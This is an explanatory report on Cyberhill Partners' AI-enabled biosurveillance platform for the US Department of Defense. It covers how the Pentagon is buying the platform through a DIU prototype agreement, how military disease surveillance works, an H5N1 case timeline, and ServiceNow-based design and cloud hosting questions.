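# The Biosurveillance Information Platform: Cyberhill's AI system for tracking biological threats for the Pentagon

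## What was announced, and how the US military watches for disease now

The Biosurveillance Information Platform (BIP) is software that Cyberhill Partners, a professional services firm in Austin, Texas, is building for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). It is meant to help military analysts find, assess and report biological threats, and to give commanders a single overview of them. Biosurveillance means gathering and interpreting information about disease and biological hazards to give early warning and inform decision-makers. The US military already does a great deal of this, using epidemiologists, emailed reports and several pieces of software. Cyberhill's main argument for the platform is that these need to be connected.

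### The June 2026 release

The main public source on the platform is a Cyberhill Partners press release, *Cyberhill Develops AI-Enabled Biosurveillance Mission Applications for the Department of War* (June 30, 2026). In it, the company promises one shared workspace where analysts and commanders can spot a biological threat, identify it and decide how to respond. Cyberhill says this work has historically been done with disconnected tools. Bringing it together would support mission planning and force health protection, the military's term for measures that keep troops healthy enough to carry out their mission.

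Cyberhill names four jobs for AI inside the platform:

- Translating and enriching open-source reports from around the world. An open-source report is any publicly available item, such as a news story or a health ministry notice, and has nothing to do with open-source software. Cyberhill does not define "enrichment"; in software of this kind the word usually means attaching facts such as the place, the date and the number of cases to a raw text.
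- Classifying diseases automatically.
- Modeling the course that an outbreak might take, and helping to plan countermeasures.
- Drafting intelligence products, which are the finished reports and briefings that analysts send to others. Cyberhill says these drafts will preserve traceability, so that a reader can follow a statement back to the source that supports it.

Cyberhill describes all four as "under development" and the platform as a whole as "being built". The company gives no accuracy figures, delivery date or list of data sources. The work falls under a prototype agreement with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys prototypes of commercial technology for military use. Such agreements are contracts outside most ordinary federal procurement rules. Cyberhill had announced a DIU award for biosurveillance software in March 2025.

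It is wrong to describe the platform as built, and no public report from July 2026 appears to support that description. The copies of the release on news websites only repeat Cyberhill's text. *Defense Department Issues CSO for AI-Powered Biosurveillance Data Analysis Platform* (Petersen, 2026) describes the Pentagon as still looking for a cloud-based tool for its biosurveillance analysts. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov dates the article to July 20, but the description matches the original call for bids, which came before the 2025 award, so it doesn't show how far Cyberhill has got.

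Cyberhill adapts business software for large organizations. It says it has done more than 1,000 such projects and has worked on AI with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies for over a decade. The underlying product comes from ServiceNow, a listed US software company whose cloud-based platform helps organizations turn internal procedures into digital workflows. A 2022 contract with the US health department, for example, covered grants, personnel services and equipment records. Cyberhill is responsible for building the disease-specific parts of the biosurveillance platform, including the analysts' screens and the AI functions.

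### Two ways of looking for an outbreak

The Pentagon's health agency defines biosurveillance broadly. According to Defense Health Agency's *Public Health Preparedness*, a March 2024 article, the term covers gathering, integrating, interpreting and communicating information about threats and disease activity in people, animals or plants. The aims are early detection, a shared understanding of the situation and better decisions. Rear Admiral Brandon Taylor, the agency's public health director, used food poisoning to show how broad the definition is. The unit is just as sick whether an enemy tainted the food or the cook failed to wash his hands, so analysts should not wait to learn the cause before raising the alarm.

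Analysts look for outbreaks in two kinds of material. Event-based surveillance means searching news, official notices, journals and other unstructured reports for signs of unusual events. Indicator-based surveillance means watching regular counts, such as clinic visits and laboratory results, for a rise above the normal level.

Counting clinic visits and diagnoses covers some weaknesses of monitoring news and ministry notices, and vice versa. Counts can reveal an outbreak only where someone is already counting, and only if the illness fits an existing category. In December 2024, for example, military analysts were mapping an outbreak of undiagnosed illness in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A table of diagnoses has no category for an unidentified illness, and the US military has no network of clinics there whose visits it could count. News and ministry notices can reveal such an outbreak,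 but journalists repeat one another, early case numbers are often wrong, and a lack of reports from a region may mean either that people there are healthy or that no reporters are there.

Case counts allow comparisons that news reports cannot. The *Annual review of reportable medical events at Military Health System facilities* (2026) compares the military's 2025 record with national figures. It notes that civilian authorities reported a fall in COVID-19 hospitalization rates between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons, and that the military's own hospitals and clinics saw a similar decline.

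### A military surveillance unit at work

The Armed Forces Health Surveillance Division, part of the Defense Health Agency, is the US military's central body for disease surveillance. It has three branches. One analyzes service members' accumulated health records, another coordinates a worldwide network of partners that study emerging infections, and the third, the Integrated Biosurveillance Branch, watches for current threats. This third branch dates from 2012 and does work very similar to what Cyberhill describes. The division's *2024 Annual Report* details the branch's output, and the division's current web page still lists the same three branches.

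Epidemiologists in the branch's Alert and Response Operations section start each day by reading academic journals, blogs, media reports, public health agency notices and news feeds. They also use Biofeeds, a program from the Department of Homeland Security's biosurveillance center that collects items from the web. Together these sources cover thousands of publications. Since May 2024 the section has summarized the results in a daily early-warning email, which lists the top emerging health threats that could affect operations in each geographic combatant command (a US military headquarters responsible for a region, such as Indo-Pacific Command). By the end of that year the email also included continuing coverage, requested by commands, of mpox in Africa and the conflicts in Gaza and Ukraine.

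The section also writes a weekly Health Surveillance Update, which assesses how much the events that the daily email reports to command surgeons matter to the military. It produced 51 of these updates in 2024. Analysts combine the open-source material behind the daily email with the military's own laboratory results, records of medical visits and disease reports. They also use material from the World Health Organization (WHO), foreign health ministries and the Pentagon's medical intelligence center. Some of this is "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which the government does not release freely.

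For the most important events, the section writes a one-page executive summary that covers the issue, background, discussion and recommendations. It wrote only five in 2024. Three covered the year's first human cases in the United States of the animal influenza viruses H1N2v, H3N2v and H5N1. The other two covered mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, first when WHO declared it an international emergency in August and again when the first US case of a strain called clade I appeared in November. According to the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Division, each summary went out on the day that WHO or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) confirmed the event.

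Only five pages a year are chosen from thousands of publications, so drafting executive summaries can take up very little of an analyst's time. Software that drafts them would save few hours. It could save far more on the daily and weekly products and the reading behind them.

The section also supported five military exercises during 2024, and those reports went to people who had deployed troops or were about to.

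| Exercise | Where | What the section supplied | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able Resolve | Indo-Pacific Command | Twice-daily "injects", the pieces of information that organizers feed to players | A practice biological threat |
| African Lion | Ghana, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia | 13 reports in six weeks | 25 events, 15 diseases and other health threats |
| Balikatan | Philippines | 13 reports in three weeks | 30 events, 15 diseases and other health conditions |
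| Cobra Gold | Thailand | 3 weekly reports beforehand, 10 daily reports during the exercise | 52 events, 30 diseases and other health threats |
| Steadfast Defender | Europe | Background reports on six countries | Foodborne, respiratory, tick-borne and animal-borne disease |

The "events" varied widely. In the Philippines they included dangerous heat as well as dengue, typhoid and a measles alert. During African Lion they included Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever, which can be fatal, and hepatitis A in strawberries. For African Lion the analysts relied mainly on open-source media. Automatic translation ought to help most in that situation, since much of the press in Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia publishes in Arabic or French. But errors would also be hard to catch, because the section had few other sources to check against.

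### The tools behind the reports

Three systems hold most of what the section uses besides the open web.

The Health Surveillance Explorer is a web map of health threats and outbreaks worldwide. The branch's mapping section created it in 2018, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency hosts it for anyone with a military access card. The mapping section added special layers for three of the 2024 exercises. The Balikatan layer combined reported events with laboratory-based surveillance from the emerging infections branch, assessments of base camp conditions and risk estimates for disease-carrying insects. Another addition that year shows animal outbreaks from the World Organisation for Animal Health's database, so users can overlay animal and human disease on one map.

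ESSENCE, short for Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-based Epidemics, searches records of visits to military hospitals and clinics. It is used for syndromic surveillance, which is quick but imprecise because it tracks groups of symptoms, such as fever with a cough, without waiting for a laboratory diagnosis.

The Disease Reporting System internet, or DRSi, holds diagnoses that military medical staff have to report. Cases reach DRSi later than clinic visits reach ESSENCE, but they reflect a doctor's judgment. The alert section checks DRSi daily, and in 2024 it used the system's data to maintain running lists of cases for 17 high-priority diseases.

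The branch's coverage of mpox in 2024 gives an idea of how badly these pieces fit together. The disease appeared in executive summaries, the weekly update, the daily email, a weekly graphic that staff call the mpox placemat, a dashboard for Africa Command inside the Health Surveillance Explorer, and an older dashboard of cases among military patients. The placemat alone drew on media reports, journals, WHO, the African Union's health agency and DRSi, with maps and charts from a different section of the branch. The branch also maintains a second Health Surveillance Explorer on the military's classified network, and analysts prepare a separate classified slide for a briefing every two weeks. Cyberhill does not say in its release which of these networks the platform would run on.

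This lends some support to the complaint about disconnected tools, but a well-connected system could also produce six mpox products, because different readers want different formats. The branch's forecasting staff have also written their own code to combine civilian and military data, so some of the data is already connected. Cyberhill doesn't say how many hours analysts spend copying material from one system to another, which would settle the matter.

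The Armed Forces Health Surveillance Division already presents its Health Surveillance Explorer as a central place that gathers information from many sources into a comprehensive operational picture, which is close to what Cyberhill says of its platform. The Explorer recorded a little over 17,500 views in 2024, 14% more than the year before, but still only about 48 a day for a tool open to the whole department. Emails may suit busy readers better than a map they have to log in to. If so, putting everything in one place will not by itself change how commanders get their information. The stronger argument for the platform is that analysts would do their work in it, from the first foreign news item to the finished report, whereas the Explorer mainly displays what they have already found.

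### One case: bird flu from a dairy farm

In spring 2024, the branch had to respond to the first human infection linked to the spread of H5N1 avian influenza among American dairy cows. The public record is detailed enough to establish the order of events.

The US Department of Agriculture confirmed an avian influenza outbreak among dairy cattle in Texas and Kansas a week before the first Texas human case became public (The Washington Times, 2024), so about March 25. Around March 27, a worker on a commercial dairy farm in Texas developed conjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eye (CDC, 2024). The patient had no other symptoms (Texas Department of State Health Services, *DSHS reports first human case of avian influenza in Texas*, 2024). The patient had a flu test late that week, the CDC ran the confirming test over the weekend, and Texas announced the result on Monday, April 1. In a health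 alert, state officials counted this as the second human H5N1 case identified in the United States (Texas Department of State Health Services, *First Case of Novel Influenza A (H5N1) in Texas, March 2024*, 2024). On April 5, the CDC issued a national advisory to clinicians, state health departments and the public (*Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Virus*, 2024).

The military analysts wrote one of their five executive summaries about the case in April. They say they produced it the day the case was confirmed. They then followed the virus in the weekly update as human cases grew to at least 70. The daily early-warning email did not exist until May, so it played no part in the first alert.

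The military's clinic data was very unlikely to provide the first warning. ESSENCE and DRSi cover people who get their care through the military, so a civilian farm worker would normally appear in neither. Even if the patient had been a soldier's spouse, one sore eye would not have stood out among the ordinary eye complaints in ESSENCE, and DRSi would have shown nothing until someone tested for influenza. The two systems could help show whether anyone in the military population was also falling ill. The warning had to come from public announcements, the first of which concerned animals.

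A summary on the day of confirmation is fast, but it came about a week after the cattle announcement. To use that week, someone had to read a livestock notice as a warning about people who work with livestock. Translation would not have helped, because the notice was in English and came from a federal department, and faster drafting would have saved a few hours at best. Software could have helped by connecting the cattle outbreak to the risk to workers and alerting an analyst early. It is unknown whether Cyberhill's classification function will attempt this, since "automated disease classification" might mean only labeling an article with the disease it mentions. An outbreak first reported in a provincial newspaper abroad would be a much harder test of the translation function.

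### Who might use the platform

Cyberhill does not name the units that will use the platform. The surveillance division is the obvious candidate, and the company's earlier announcement offers some evidence for this. In it, Taylor, the Defense Health Agency's public health director, supported the project and said that by bringing in commercial innovation, "we will strengthen our biosurveillance infrastructure" (Cyberhill Partners, 2025). The surveillance division belongs to Taylor's part of the agency.

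Taylor had wanted something like this for a while. In the Defense Health Agency article of March 2024, he called his agency the ideal home for a biosurveillance "hub" and "portal". Juan Ubiera, who heads the Integrated Biosurveillance Branch, described the hub there as a network of analysts who exchange information about a threat, and the portal as the software that carries their findings to the rest of the Pentagon. Cyberhill's platform sounds a lot like the portal. Ubiera expected AI to expand what the analysts could investigate and report.

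Still, the resemblance and the supportive quotation do not prove that the division is a customer. The office in charge of the 2025 project, that of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear, Chemical, and Biological Defense Programs, is outside the Defense Health Agency. Its representative in the same announcement, Ian Watson, spoke about deterring or defeating an adversary's biological weapons. A tool for that purpose might go first to intelligence analysts or a combatant command's staff. In September 2025, six months after the award, the Defense Health Agency reported that Ubiera's branch was still improving the early-warning content on its existing tool, the Health Surveillance Explorer. Cyberhill has not said whether its platform would replace the Explorer, supply it with data or operate alongside it.

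The Army is interested in the same kind of software. Vincent (2026), *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats*, covers an October 2026 briefing on the service's new biodefense strategy. Alison Tamasi, a division chief at the Army agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, said the Army was looking "very heavily" at AI to integrate and sort biosurveillance data. Lieutenant Colonel David Kingery, who led work on the strategy, described an effort to combine several streams of data and speed up early analysis, always with a human in the loop. He also stressed that the Army's data systems must work with those of the other services. The article does not mention Cyberhill, so it is unclear whether the Army will use the company's platform or a separate system.

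## How the Pentagon is buying the platform

The purchase began in 2024, when the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies to propose software for the Pentagon's biosurveillance analysts. Seventy-eight companies responded, and in March 2025 DIU announced awards to five of them, including Cyberhill, for 12 to 24 months of prototype work. Cyberhill's June 2026 release came about 15 months after the awards, when the AI functions were still under development. Since then, neither Cyberhill nor DIU appears to have announced that the prototype is complete or that the Pentagon has ordered a production version.

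### The 2024 call

The original text of DIU's call does not seem to be online any more, since the unit's website lists only open calls. The best surviving account is Petersen's short article, which carries a misleading date of July 2026. An older copy of the article at Executive Gov appears beside news from August 2025. Responses were due on June 7 and the awards were made in March 2025, so the call dates from 2024.

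DIU wanted a cloud-based system to help analysts answer questions about biological and health threats. The system would take in data, use AI to produce "anticipatory analysis" of what is likely to happen next, and keep every level of command informed. DIU expected to make several awards. It preferred companies that had developed software at the Top Secret level, which suggests it wanted at least the option of running the system on classified networks.

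The competition was a "commercial solutions opening", the standard way the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys prototypes. The current rules, set out in DIU's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), took effect on March 13, 2026 and replaced a 2020 version, so some details may have been different when Cyberhill applied. A company first sends a brief of about five pages or 15 slides. DIU judges whether the idea is relevant, feasible and new to government, without ranking the briefs against each other. It then invites a few companies to pitch, and they must give a rough price, a schedule and any limits on the government's use of their intellectual property. Companies that pass this stage write a full proposal, with a statement of work and a total price, and negotiate terms. All submissions must be unclassified, even if the system might later hold classified information.

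The Defense Innovation Unit's *Work With Us* page advertises awards "often" within 60 to 90 days. DIU announced the biosurveillance awards 291 days after the June 7 deadline, on March 25, 2025. It may have signed the agreements some weeks earlier, but the purchase was still slow by its own standard. DIU has not explained why. It may have been waiting for money, since the current rules let it keep a promising pitch on hold for up to 180 days while it looks for funds.

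### What the Pentagon asked for

In November 2024, DIU and the Japanese defense ministry's Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics Agency (ATLA) described the need more fully in a separate prize contest. The contest offered $300,000 in awards and was aimed mainly at startups and other companies new to defense work. Entrants could tackle biosurveillance, disinformation or both. Cyberhill's award did not come from this contest.

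The guide for entrants, *U.S.-Japan Global Innovation Challenge* by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and ATLA, nevertheless describes the biosurveillance need in much the same terms as the trade article on the 2024 call. Both mention a cloud-based system, anticipatory analysis, awareness for "all levels of command" and several expected awards. The guide even invites companies to name their partners in their "solution briefs", although the prize contest required a slide deck instead. DIU most likely reused text from its 2024 call, so the guide is good evidence of what the call asked for, though not of its exact wording.

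DIU wanted a platform, with the infrastructure and data displays, that human analysts would use to produce warnings. It writes that the system is "not intended to be an early warning algorithm", which would read the data and raise the alarm itself. A buyer could judge such an algorithm largely by how many real outbreaks it caught and how many false alarms it raised. A platform for analysts is harder to judge because, if an outbreak goes unnoticed, the fault may lie with the software, the analyst or the data.

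DIU blurs this distinction by also asking for "anomaly detection", which means automatically spotting unusual patterns in streams of data. Software that picks out items for an analyst partly determines what the analyst sees. If it ranks a real outbreak 400th on a list, probably nobody will read about it. So the usual measures of accuracy still apply to that part of the system, even if a human issues every warning.

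DIU also wanted the system to combine public health, biodefense, environmental and intelligence data, including data from other US agencies and foreign partners, and show it on maps and timelines. It wanted analysts to be able to answer unplanned questions quickly. It also wanted the system to connect to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort to link sensors and commanders across the services and with allies. DIU preferred products that customers had already deployed for similar purposes and did not want academic research proposals.

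Cyberhill's two public releases cover some items on this list more fully than others. A gap in the right-hand column means only that neither release describes the feature.

| What DIU asked for in the US-Japan guide | What Cyberhill has announced |
|---|---|
| Taking in, structuring and linking data from many sources | Translation and enrichment of public reports from around the world (2026) |
| Spotting anomalies in streams of data | "AI-powered threat detection" (2025); not among the four AI functions listed in 2026 |
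| Anticipatory analysis of health questions | Models of an outbreak's course and help with planning countermeasures (2026) |
| Situational awareness for all levels of command | One workspace for analysts and operational commanders (2026) |
| Reports and decision-support tools for leaders | AI-drafted intelligence products with traceability (2026) |
| Connections to CJADC2 and to existing controlled data | Unspecified "intelligence integrations" (2026) |
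| Open software architecture and interfaces to outside software | Nothing specific |

Cyberhill promises translation and traceability, neither of which DIU lists in its biosurveillance requirements. DIU's guide also gives no numerical targets, such as a minimum share of outbreaks to catch, a limit on false alarms or a time limit for answering a question. The agreements that DIU signed with the winners may include such targets, but those agreements are not public.

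### The winning teams

Smith (2025), in *Five Companies Win DIU Contract to Enhance DOD Biosurveillance*, reported five winners. Three of them were a single team. In its own announcement that week, Cyberhill Partners described one contract, which it would carry out with data.world and KUNGFU.AI. So there seem to have been three separate efforts:

- Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, would fit biosurveillance technology into the Pentagon's existing operational systems.
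- Bana Solutions would provide an IT system for taking in data and displaying the findings.
- Cyberhill, data.world and KUNGFU.AI would provide secure software, AI analytics and a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a virus, the district where it appeared and the newspaper that reported it.

Cyberhill did not say which partner would do what. Data.world sold software for cataloging and governing an organization's data, so it probably handled the knowledge graph. KUNGFU.AI, an AI consultancy, presumably worked on threat detection.

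It is unclear whether DIU meant the three efforts to be rivals or parts of one system. In the US-Japan guide, DIU says it does not expect a single company to cover every area and may help bidders form teams. That fits a division of labor in which Bana brings in and displays the data, Cyberhill's team analyzes it, and Booz Allen connects the result to military systems. But by June 2026 Cyberhill Partners was describing a single environment for analysts and commanders, with its own screens and integrations, which overlap with the other two roles. The Pentagon may have wanted some overlap to compare products, or Cyberhill's share of the work may have grown.

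Neither Booz Allen nor Bana appears to have published anything about its biosurveillance prototype since the awards. The companies may have finished the work, stopped it or continued it without publicity. Their silence is only weak evidence of failure, because Cyberhill also seems to have gone 15 months between announcements.

### ServiceNow's purchase of data.world

In the June 2026 release, Cyberhill presents ServiceNow as its partner and doesn't mention data.world or KUNGFU.AI. ServiceNow announced its plan to buy data.world in May 2025, two months after the biosurveillance award, and completed the purchase in July (ServiceNow, 2025). It intended to add data.world's catalog and governance software to the ServiceNow AI Platform.

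No public source appears to say that the acquisition led Cyberhill to use ServiceNow for the biosurveillance project, though the dates fit and Cyberhill named no underlying platform in its 2025 announcement. A simpler explanation is that Cyberhill usually adapts commercial software. Jake McAndrew, its chief operating officer, said that the company's customers already trust ServiceNow's platform and that using it lets Cyberhill concentrate on the military applications. Cyberhill might have chosen ServiceNow before the acquisition, or might have chosen it anyway.

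If data.world's software is still part of the design, the change of ownership would explain why Cyberhill no longer lists it separately. It would not explain the absence of KUNGFU.AI, which may have left the project, finished its part, or been left out because the release was about Cyberhill and ServiceNow.

### How a prototype agreement works

Cyberhill's prototype agreement is an "other transaction" under 10 USC 4022. The Defense Innovation Unit defines "prototype" broadly, to include a proof of concept, a pilot, a new military use for a commercial product, and software developed in short cycles. Building disease-tracking tools on top of commercial workflow software easily fits this definition. The Pentagon may buy only as much as it needs to test whether the prototype is feasible or useful to the military.

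Congress designed these agreements partly to attract companies that avoid military work because of the paperwork. The legal term for these companies, "nontraditional defense contractors", is slightly misleading because the test is based on accounting rules rather than experience. A company qualifies if, for at least a year before the call, it has performed no Pentagon contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the federal cost accounting standards. Cyberhill could therefore qualify despite more than a decade of defense work, though its status is not public. If no nontraditional contractor contributes to a significant extent, the companies normally have to pay a third of the cost. Booz Allen is the winner most likely to have had to consider this requirement.

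Government officials decide in writing whether a prototype has succeeded. They can do so on any of three grounds:

- The project met its key technical goals.
- It satisfied the success metrics in the agreement.
- It produced an especially favorable or unexpected result that justifies moving to production.

The last of these leaves a lot of room for judgment. For example, if Cyberhill's disease classifier missed its accuracy target but analysts found the drafting tool far more useful than expected, officials could still call the project a success. They can also declare success early and move one useful part into production while work on the others continues, so analysts might use the translation function daily well before the outbreak models are ready. A report that the prototype was "successful" could therefore refer to only some of its parts, and its meaning would depend on the measure officials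 used.

March 2027 is also only an approximate end date. DIU's 24-month guideline applies "generally", and DIU and a company can agree to change the work so the technology serves another purpose or federal customer. This flexibility suits software for analysts, who often can't say exactly what they need until they have tried an early version.

### From prototype to production

A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition. The law's two main conditions are that the government chose the company competitively for the prototype and that the company completed it successfully. DIU's contest among 78 companies should meet the first condition. If officials judged Cyberhill's prototype a success, the Pentagon could negotiate with Cyberhill alone, without reopening bidding to the companies that lost in 2024, but it would not have to buy anything.

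Contract values can grow quickly at this stage. Vannevar Labs of Palo Alto, California, built a prototype for DIU that helps US and allied forces exploit adversaries' publicly available digital data. Defense Daily's *DIU Awards Vannevar Labs Contract To Transition Data Analysis Solution Into Production* reports that DIU followed it with a production award worth $16 million at first and potentially $99 million. That product also works with open-source material, but a biosurveillance system has different users and data, so its cost can't be estimated from this award.

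The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) that DIU made 450 prototype awards in fiscal years 2016 through 2023. According to the report, DIU said that 51% of completed prototypes had moved to production. That rate is a reasonable but rough starting estimate for Cyberhill. It leaves out prototypes that companies never completed, so the odds on the day of an award are probably lower. They are lower still if the Pentagon intends to keep only one of the three biosurveillance efforts. Even if a product wins a production contract, soldiers and analysts may not use it much.

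GAO's main criticism was that DIU had no good way to measure its progress. Under its DIU 3.0 strategy, the unit aims to deliver commercial technology at scale for the military's most critical needs and to work more closely with the services and combatant commands. But according to GAO, DIU had not set performance goals or metrics for this aim or identified which information to collect. William Russell, a GAO director, told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had already shown it could quickly prototype and deliver commercial technology, and that goals and metrics would help its leaders correct course.

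The review came out a month before the biosurveillance awards and concerns DIU as a whole, and DIU may have fixed some of the problems since. DIU's rules require every prototype agreement, including Cyberhill's, to set out the conditions for successful completion. But Cyberhill could meet every condition, and DIU might still be unable to show that the project had improved the military's defenses against disease.

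### Cost and public scrutiny

Neither Cyberhill nor DIU appears to have published the contract's value, and Smith's report on the awards gives no figure. DIU also disclosed no values when it hired three companies for one year to automate the management of its own programs, according to Defense Daily's *DIU Awards Prototype Contracts To Streamline Program Execution*.

The Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program leads the project, so its account for advanced prototypes is an obvious candidate to fund the platform, though no source found so far ties the two together. HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program*, a page on a website that tracks federal spending, lists $290.1 million for the account in fiscal 2025, up from $78.8 million in 2021, and a request of $272.9 million for 2026. Part of the money is for giving forces a real-time view of chemical and biological hazards,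 including work to feed hazard data into command systems, and the program does use other transactions. But the account also pays for drug development, protective equipment and decontamination, and its public description does not mention Cyberhill's platform.

The platform may not have its own budget line. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists research spending under broad headings, such as $149.2 million for Army "Medical Technology" in fiscal 2027. A heading that large could easily include a single software prototype without naming it.

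Cyberhill's agreement has no published value, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives the head of GAO the right to examine the companies' records. An agreement must include this right if total payments under it exceed $5 million, but DIU's rules do not require it for smaller ones.

DIU treats companies' briefs, pitches and proposals as confidential, which protects trade secrets and probably encourages firms to apply. Federal law on the integrity of procurement still applies to the competition. The short first brief, negotiable terms and freedom to revise the work are advantages for companies over an ordinary defense contract. The public, however, has not seen Cyberhill's technical goals or success metrics, and DIU and the company can change the work by mutual agreement. If officials declare the prototype a success, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Cyberhill met the original goals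 or easier ones agreed on later.

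## What ServiceNow supplies and what Cyberhill adds

According to Cyberhill Partners, ServiceNow provides the platform's "application, workflow, and AI services foundation", and Cyberhill adds the analysts' screens, the intelligence integrations and the AI functions for the mission. Cyberhill has published no design documents, so the exact division of work is unknown. Translation, for example, could come from a ServiceNow service or from a separate language model that Cyberhill connects. ServiceNow's page *Put AI to work for government* advertises ready-made support for 24 languages and custom work for any other. Local newspapers around the world use far more than 24 languages, so Cyberhill would probably have to add some.

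### The parts that ServiceNow provides

ServiceNow became known for its IT help desk software. When an employee reports a broken laptop, the software opens a ticket, sends it to the right team and tracks it until someone closes it. A disease report could go through the same steps. The description below covers ServiceNow's standard product because Cyberhill has not said which parts the platform uses.

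ServiceNow stores information as records in tables. Each record is a row, such as a ticket, with fields for its number, description, priority, state (such as "new" or "closed") and the person responsible. Developers can create a new table that inherits these fields and add their own. Cyberhill could make a table of disease reports this way, with added fields for country, symptoms and number of cases, and would get numbering and assignment without writing code for them.

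Workflow rules act on the records. Each has a trigger, usually some conditions, and one or more actions. For example, when a new report mentions a death, a rule could set the priority to high and notify the duty analyst. These rules involve no AI and do only what their author specified.

Data connectors bring in material from other systems, either by copying it at intervals or reading it in place. *Driving government efficiency* (Walters, 2025) describes ServiceNow's version, Workflow Data Fabric, as a layer that links workflows to an organization's data regardless of which system holds it. Someone still has to get permission from the other system's owner and match up the fields. If one database records the day a patient fell ill and another records the day a doctor filed the report, combining the two will distort the outbreak's timeline.

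An AI agent uses a language model to choose its own steps toward a goal. Walters, who runs ServiceNow's public-sector business, says customers can set up agents by describing them in ordinary language and monitor them with the same tools. ServiceNow's first ready-made "AI specialist" for government customers handles password resets, software access and network problems, according to Pipeline's *ServiceNow Powers Government Reinvention With Trusted AI*, a reprinted company announcement. A wrong disease label may draw no complaints, whereas an employee who still can't log in will soon complain about a failed password reset.

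Access rules control who can read or change each table and field. A user who is allowed to open a report about illness at a base might see the number of patients but not their names.

ServiceNow's audit log records the old value, the new value, the time and the user's name for each change to tables where administrators have turned it on. An inspector could see who changed a case count from 13 to 11, but not whether 11 is correct. The traceability that Cyberhill promises differs because it requires a link from each statement to its supporting document.

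### One report from arrival to closure

The town, outbreak and base in the following example are fictional. The steps show how ServiceNow's standard parts could handle a report, not how Cyberhill's platform handles one.

1. At 6:10 a.m. a connector collects a story from a newspaper in the port town of Saro. Eleven people with high fevers have gone to the district hospital, two of them have died, and malaria tests were negative. The software creates a record with the original text, a translation and a link to the story, and sets its state to "new".
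2. A workflow rule finds that Saro is 30 kilometers from Camp Alder, where 400 US troops are training. It raises the priority and assigns the record to the analysts who cover the region.
3. An AI agent fills in the place, date and number of cases and suggests the category "fever of unknown cause". It also finds a government notice about flooding in the district three days earlier.
4. An analyst checks the original story and sees that the agent added the two deaths to the 11 patients and got 13. The analyst corrects the number, asks a partner laboratory what it knows and changes the state to "awaiting information". A colleague reviews the assessment before it goes to the camp's medical staff, who tell troops to stay out of floodwater.
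5. Five days later the laboratory identifies leptospirosis, a bacterial disease that people catch from water or soil contaminated with animal urine. No soldier has fallen ill. The analyst records the cause and closes the report.

The help-desk model works well for much of this, particularly assignment and review, but less well for closing reports. A repaired laptop is a finished job, but fever could return to Saro with the next flood. Analysts would therefore need an easy way to reopen reports, and a manager who judged them by how quickly they closed reports would encourage them to close reports too soon.

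Cyberhill would also have to store each dated case count as a separate record. A ticket normally shows only the current value of a field and leaves earlier values in the log, but epidemiologists need to see all the counts side by side to tell whether an outbreak is growing.

Help desks also deal with duplicates. When a server fails and 200 employees call, a help desk can attach all 200 tickets to one underlying problem. Analysts could group ten newspaper stories under one outbreak in the same way. But matching the stories is much harder than matching the tickets, because stories about the same outbreak may be in different languages and give different case counts.

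### Connecting the facts in a knowledge graph

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a link with three parts: a thing, a relationship and another thing. A careful designer also attaches a source and a date to each link. On the second day of the fictional outbreak, the graph might contain these facts:

| Thing | Relationship | Thing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report | describes illness in | Saro | The story itself |
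| Saro District Hospital | is treating | The fever patients | The story itself |
| The fever cluster | has as a suspected cause | *Leptospira* bacteria | Analyst's assessment |
| Saro | is 30 km from | Camp Alder | Map database |
| Camp Alder | takes water from | Saro River | Base survey |

An analyst could then ask which bases take water from a river near a hospital with unexplained fever cases. The software would follow the links from the patients to the hospital, the town, the river and the camp, even if no single document mentioned both the fever and the camp's water supply. Ordinary tables can support the same query, but a developer usually has to plan for it. A graph makes it easier to add new kinds of links and ask unexpected questions, which is what DIU wanted.

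Wrong links can do a lot of damage. There is a Tripoli in Libya and another in Lebanon, and software that picks the wrong one will warn the wrong troops. If a later step drops the word "suspected", a guess about the bacteria appears as fact in every report that draws on the graph.

The knowledge graph that Cyberhill Partners promised in 2025 would probably have come from data.world, whose catalog was built on one, according to an announcement carried by BigDATAwire. The team expected operational testing to begin within four months, by about July 2025, so an early version of the platform may already have included the graph. Cyberhill didn't mention a knowledge graph in its 2026 release. The company may have kept data.world's technology, replaced it with ServiceNow's own tools for recording relationships, or dropped the idea.

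### Where the platform could run

The Pentagon sorts cloud services into "impact levels" (ILs) by how sensitive their information is. The definitions below come from the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's information technology. The right-hand column shows what ServiceNow currently advertises for US government customers.

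| Level | What it permits | ServiceNow cloud |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some low-sensitivity unclassified information | Government Community Cloud, which exceeds this level |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, including data that directly supports military operations | Government Community Cloud |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | National Security Cloud, open only to Pentagon organizations |
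| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | None advertised |

The Government Community Cloud also has High authorization under FedRAMP, the government-wide program for checking the security of cloud services.

A system that handled only foreign news could run at IL2. The military's surveillance analysts also use controlled unclassified information, which requires at least IL4. DISA requires IL5 or above for national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence and for commanding forces. A platform with intelligence integrations that also serves operational commanders could easily qualify. An unclassified version would therefore most likely run on the National Security Cloud, but neither Cyberhill nor the Pentagon has named the network.

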